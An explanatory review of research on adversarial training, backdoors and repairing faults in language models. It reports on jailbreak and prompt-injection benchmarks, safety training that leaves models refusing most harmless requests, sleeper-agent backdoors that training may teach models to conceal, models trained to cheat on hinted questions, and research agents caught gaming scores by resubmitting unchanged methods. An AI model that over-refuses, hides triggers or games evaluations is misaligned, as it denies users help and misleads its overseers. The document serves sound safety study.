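Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured a similar effect with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model processes. They had AI agents search for a training method that would improve a small model's score on one collection of these attacks. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score. On two other collections, which the search had not used, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and lowered the model's score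 on the other (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams of agents a different collection. Every team raised its own score, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three tests that the team had not used. The agents could choose any training method, so this is not a pure test of adversarial training, but it does show how a model can pass one set of attacks without becoming safer in general.

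Using several collections at once largely solved the problem. When the agents had to improve their results on three to five collections together, their best methods also worked on one they had never used. People still have to find or build collections that differ enough from one another.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also pass a test of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore measured the share of harmless requests each trained model still answered, and rejected any method that pushed it below 58%. One of the rejected methods reduced it to 6%.

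A developer who looked only at attack success rates would have chosen the rejected methods, even though they produced over-cautious models. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% compared with 43.1% on the StrongREJECT collection of harmful requests.

A program can count refusals, but people have to decide which requests are harmless and how many refusals to tolerate. People chose the 58% minimum, which a model could meet while refusing four in ten harmless requests. To reduce wrongful refusals, developers can add wrongly refused requests, paired with useful answers, to the training data, then test the model on harmless requests it has not trained on.

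### Faults that the attacks never trigger

Adversarial training can correct only failures that some attack produces. A backdoor is a fault that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker who doesn't find the trigger sees normal behaviour.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models, which they called "sleeper agents", and then tried to remove the backdoors. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the backdoors survived training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

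Training that only made a model better at recognising the exact trigger for a fault would be enough to make the fault harder to find. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it reads a certain phrase, and sometimes when it reads a similar one. An attacking program finds several of the similar phrases, and training corrects the model's replies to them. The model now misbehaves only on the exact phrase, so it passes more tests even though the original fault remains.

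In later attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents with open Llama models, some backdoors survived ordinary safety training and others didn't, depending on the model, how the researchers had installed the backdoor, and which algorithm had adjusted the parameters. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped most of them from responding to the trigger, but the response returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. These attempts didn't repeat the adversarial training, so they don't show whether it makes models better at recognizing triggers, but they suggest that durable backdoors are harder to install than the 2024 result implied.

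*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training can't remove a fault that researchers know about, it is even less likely to remove one that arises by itself. That isn't certain, because an accidental fault might be shallower than a backdoor that researchers deliberately trained into the model. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes faults that resemble backdoors but that models learn incidentally from their training data. A repair may remove the part of a fault that appears everywhere but leave the part that depends on a trigger.

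### Repairing a fault that somebody has found

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how well different kinds of training remove a known fault. They created the fault by training two language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen it.

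The cheating rate in the table is how often the model switched to the hinted wrong answer when given the hint, among questions it answered correctly without the hint. The last two columns show the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, the smaller model.

| Training | Cheating, GPT-OSS-20B | Cheating, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B correct, no hint | Qwen3-4B correct, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
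| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
| Then correct worked answers | 5.9% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Then unlearning | 44.7% | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| Then PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Unlearning means training the model to make its cheating answers less likely. It cut Qwen3-4B's cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, a failure that anyone checking only the cheating rate would have missed.

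Reinforcement learning left Qwen3-4B cheating as much as before, since a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all cheat. PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, avoids the problem by starting some attempts partway through a cheating answer:

1. Before training, a program collects cheating answers from the faulty model.
2. During training, it cuts these answers off at random points.
3. The model continues from each cut, and also answers the question from the beginning.
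4. The program rewards correct answers and updates the model using only the text that the model has just written.

This therefore teaches the model to recover from a mistake it has already begun to make. He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, both on ordinary reasoning problems and on the data that had caused the fault. In most settings, the fault returned least after PEARL. The exception was Qwen3-4B with the hints, where the repair from training on correct worked answers lasted longer under heavy retraining on cheating data.

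All of these repairs require somebody to notice the fault first. Knowing what triggers the fault also helps. For the cheating models, He and colleagues could pair each hint with a correct answer. They also trained models on insecure computer code, which made the models give harmful replies to many unrelated questions. This fault had no single trigger, so they had to use general safety examples instead.

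### Training on internal activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), a program directly alters a model's activations, the numbers computed between input and output, until the model fails. It then trains the model to behave well despite the alteration. In principle, this could correct a fault without anyone finding the words that trigger it. LLM-LAT, the method that left a Llama model refusing almost every harmless request, works this way.

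A more selective change can work better. One of the human proposals that Chen and colleagues collected cites an earlier experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that often agrees when a user insists on something false. When researchers copied in the model's activations from a neutral version of the same prompt, it resisted the pressure 86% of the time instead of 49%. Training the model to repeat its neutral answers under pressure raised the figure only to about 62%. The model seems to have had the better answer available. However, copying activations requires a neutral version of every prompt and doesn't fix the model permanently.

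Anthropic describes another use, in which AI agents shifted a model's activations as it wrote to steer it away from telling users what they wanted to hear. The resulting answers made cleaner training examples. None of these results involved a fault with an unknown trigger, the kind of fault where working on activations would be most useful.

### How an analyst finds a poisoned classifier

People can sometimes find a hidden fault without knowing its trigger. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) presents a procedure for doing this with image classifiers. In the simplest kind of poisoning, an attacker pastes a small patch onto some training pictures and labels them all as one target class. The trained classifier works normally except on pictures that contain the patch, which it assigns to the target class.

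In one example, a classifier sorts pictures into pandas and aeroplanes, and a patch makes it output "aeroplane". The analyst has the classifier and some test pictures, but not the training data or the patch.

1. A program makes the classifier more robust without retraining it. It adds random noise to a picture many times, has a second network clean up each copy, and takes the classifier's most common answer.
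2. The program makes adversarial examples against this sturdier version, with a limit high enough for people to see the changes.
3. The analyst looks through the altered pandas for small areas of dense, unusual colour. These are much rarer when the classifier is clean.
4. The analyst crops one of these areas, or picks a typical pixel from it and fills a square with that colour. Either gives a patch of 30 by 30 pixels.
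5. The analyst pastes the patch onto other test pictures and counts how many the original classifier now assigns to the same wrong class. If most of them switch, the classifier is probably poisoned.

The first step is necessary because the changes that fool a robust network tend to be noticeable to people, as with the altered digits. In a poisoned classifier, those changes include traces of the patch.

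Sun and colleagues tried this on six poisoned ImageNet classifiers. Their best patches made the classifiers assign 68% to 99.8% of test pictures to the target class, and in every case worked better than the attacker's own patch. Patches from MESA, an automatic method, succeeded 36% to 65% of the time, and randomly cropped patches succeeded 8% to 20% of the time.

The researchers knew what to look for, so they also recruited 15 people who knew the basics of machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors. After studying ten labelled examples, participants judged whether each of 50 classifiers was poisoned. Those using the full procedure were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a group that skipped the first step and 52% for a group that had only maps of the areas that most influenced the classifier. Each group had just five people, but the patches support the result, since those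 made with the full procedure changed 97% of answers from poisoned classifiers and 6% from clean ones.

Sun and colleagues diagnose the classifier but do not repair it. A developer could retrain it on correctly labelled pictures with the patch pasted on, but several different patches worked on the same classifier, so the analyst would have to search for patches again afterwards. The procedure also covers only patches, and an attacker can instead use a colour filter, a slight warping of the whole picture or a faint reflection as the trigger.

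### Could a program choose the suspicious area?

Sun and colleagues consider the human step an advantage. A short inspection adds little to the long time it takes to train a classifier. More importantly, they argue, an attacker could design a trigger to fool any program that picks out suspicious areas, just as adversarial examples fool classifiers. They suggest that including a person may be the only way to avoid this.

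The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. They compared human choices with random cropping, which is a very weak selector, and with MESA, which doesn't select from the same altered pictures.

A program could also test every part of an altered picture, without judging which parts look suspicious. It could divide the picture into 50 squares and run the fifth step on each. With 50 test pictures, that would take 2,500 classifications, a small job for a modern graphics processor. A patch's appearance would not affect the result, because the test measures only whether the patch changes the classifier's answers. The test would fail if no square contained a usable trace of the trigger, but an analyst would probably find nothing in that case either.

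Attackers can also target the analyst. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, point out that people generally cannot detect adversarial images and so rely on maps of what influenced the model. An attacker can manipulate these maps to hide the attack. The paper is a short position paper with no experiment, but the 52% accuracy of Sun's map group also suggests that such maps help analysts little.

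Sun and colleagues tried a camouflaged patch in black and white, the colours of a panda. The usual coloured areas did not appear, although some black areas had unusually straight edges. Less experienced analysts might have given up, but the researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures and found two patches that worked on 88.6% and 83.0% of test pictures, compared with 75.8% for the original.

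People and programs make different mistakes, and an attacker can test a trigger many thousands of times against a program but not against an analyst. So the argument gives a good reason to have a person check the program's choices, but it doesn't show that a program can't make them.

### Automated correction

Agents can now do most of the work of fixing well-known failures of language models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several failures, including political bias and one kind of jailbreak, with little human intervention. A study by Chen and colleagues, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is stronger evidence because it covers ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and invented facts, and compares the results with human ideas.

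Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used one another's results to plan their next attempts. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

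For each test, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. This mean is the nth root of the product of n shares, and the evaluation set it to zero if any test failed to improve.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never used. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

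For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and people, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck in the scoring inflates it. In Anthropic's headline result for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. This widens the difference further, because it compares the average of the agents' winning methods with the average of all six human proposals. The agents'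 best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. All the agents had read the published research, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) used one published technique. The experiment therefore shows that they didn't need a person to choose their starting point, but they may still have needed earlier human research.

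Chen and colleagues chose the tests and the ten failures, picking widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. For each candidate test, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. They also set the rules for rejecting a method that damaged the model's other abilities.

Those rules did not catch some damage to the ability to follow precise instructions, which fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The tests were too small to reject a method unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Someone would have to decide whether the repair was worth that loss, or have the agents try again with a stricter test.

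The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A monitoring model caught these cases, and none became a reported result. The monitoring model might miss cheating by agents that try harder to hide it.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. After 60 hours, the repaired model had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. Both figures cover only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

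In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. They are concerned with tasks whose results are hard to judge, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing tests could measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, so the agents have no score to improve.
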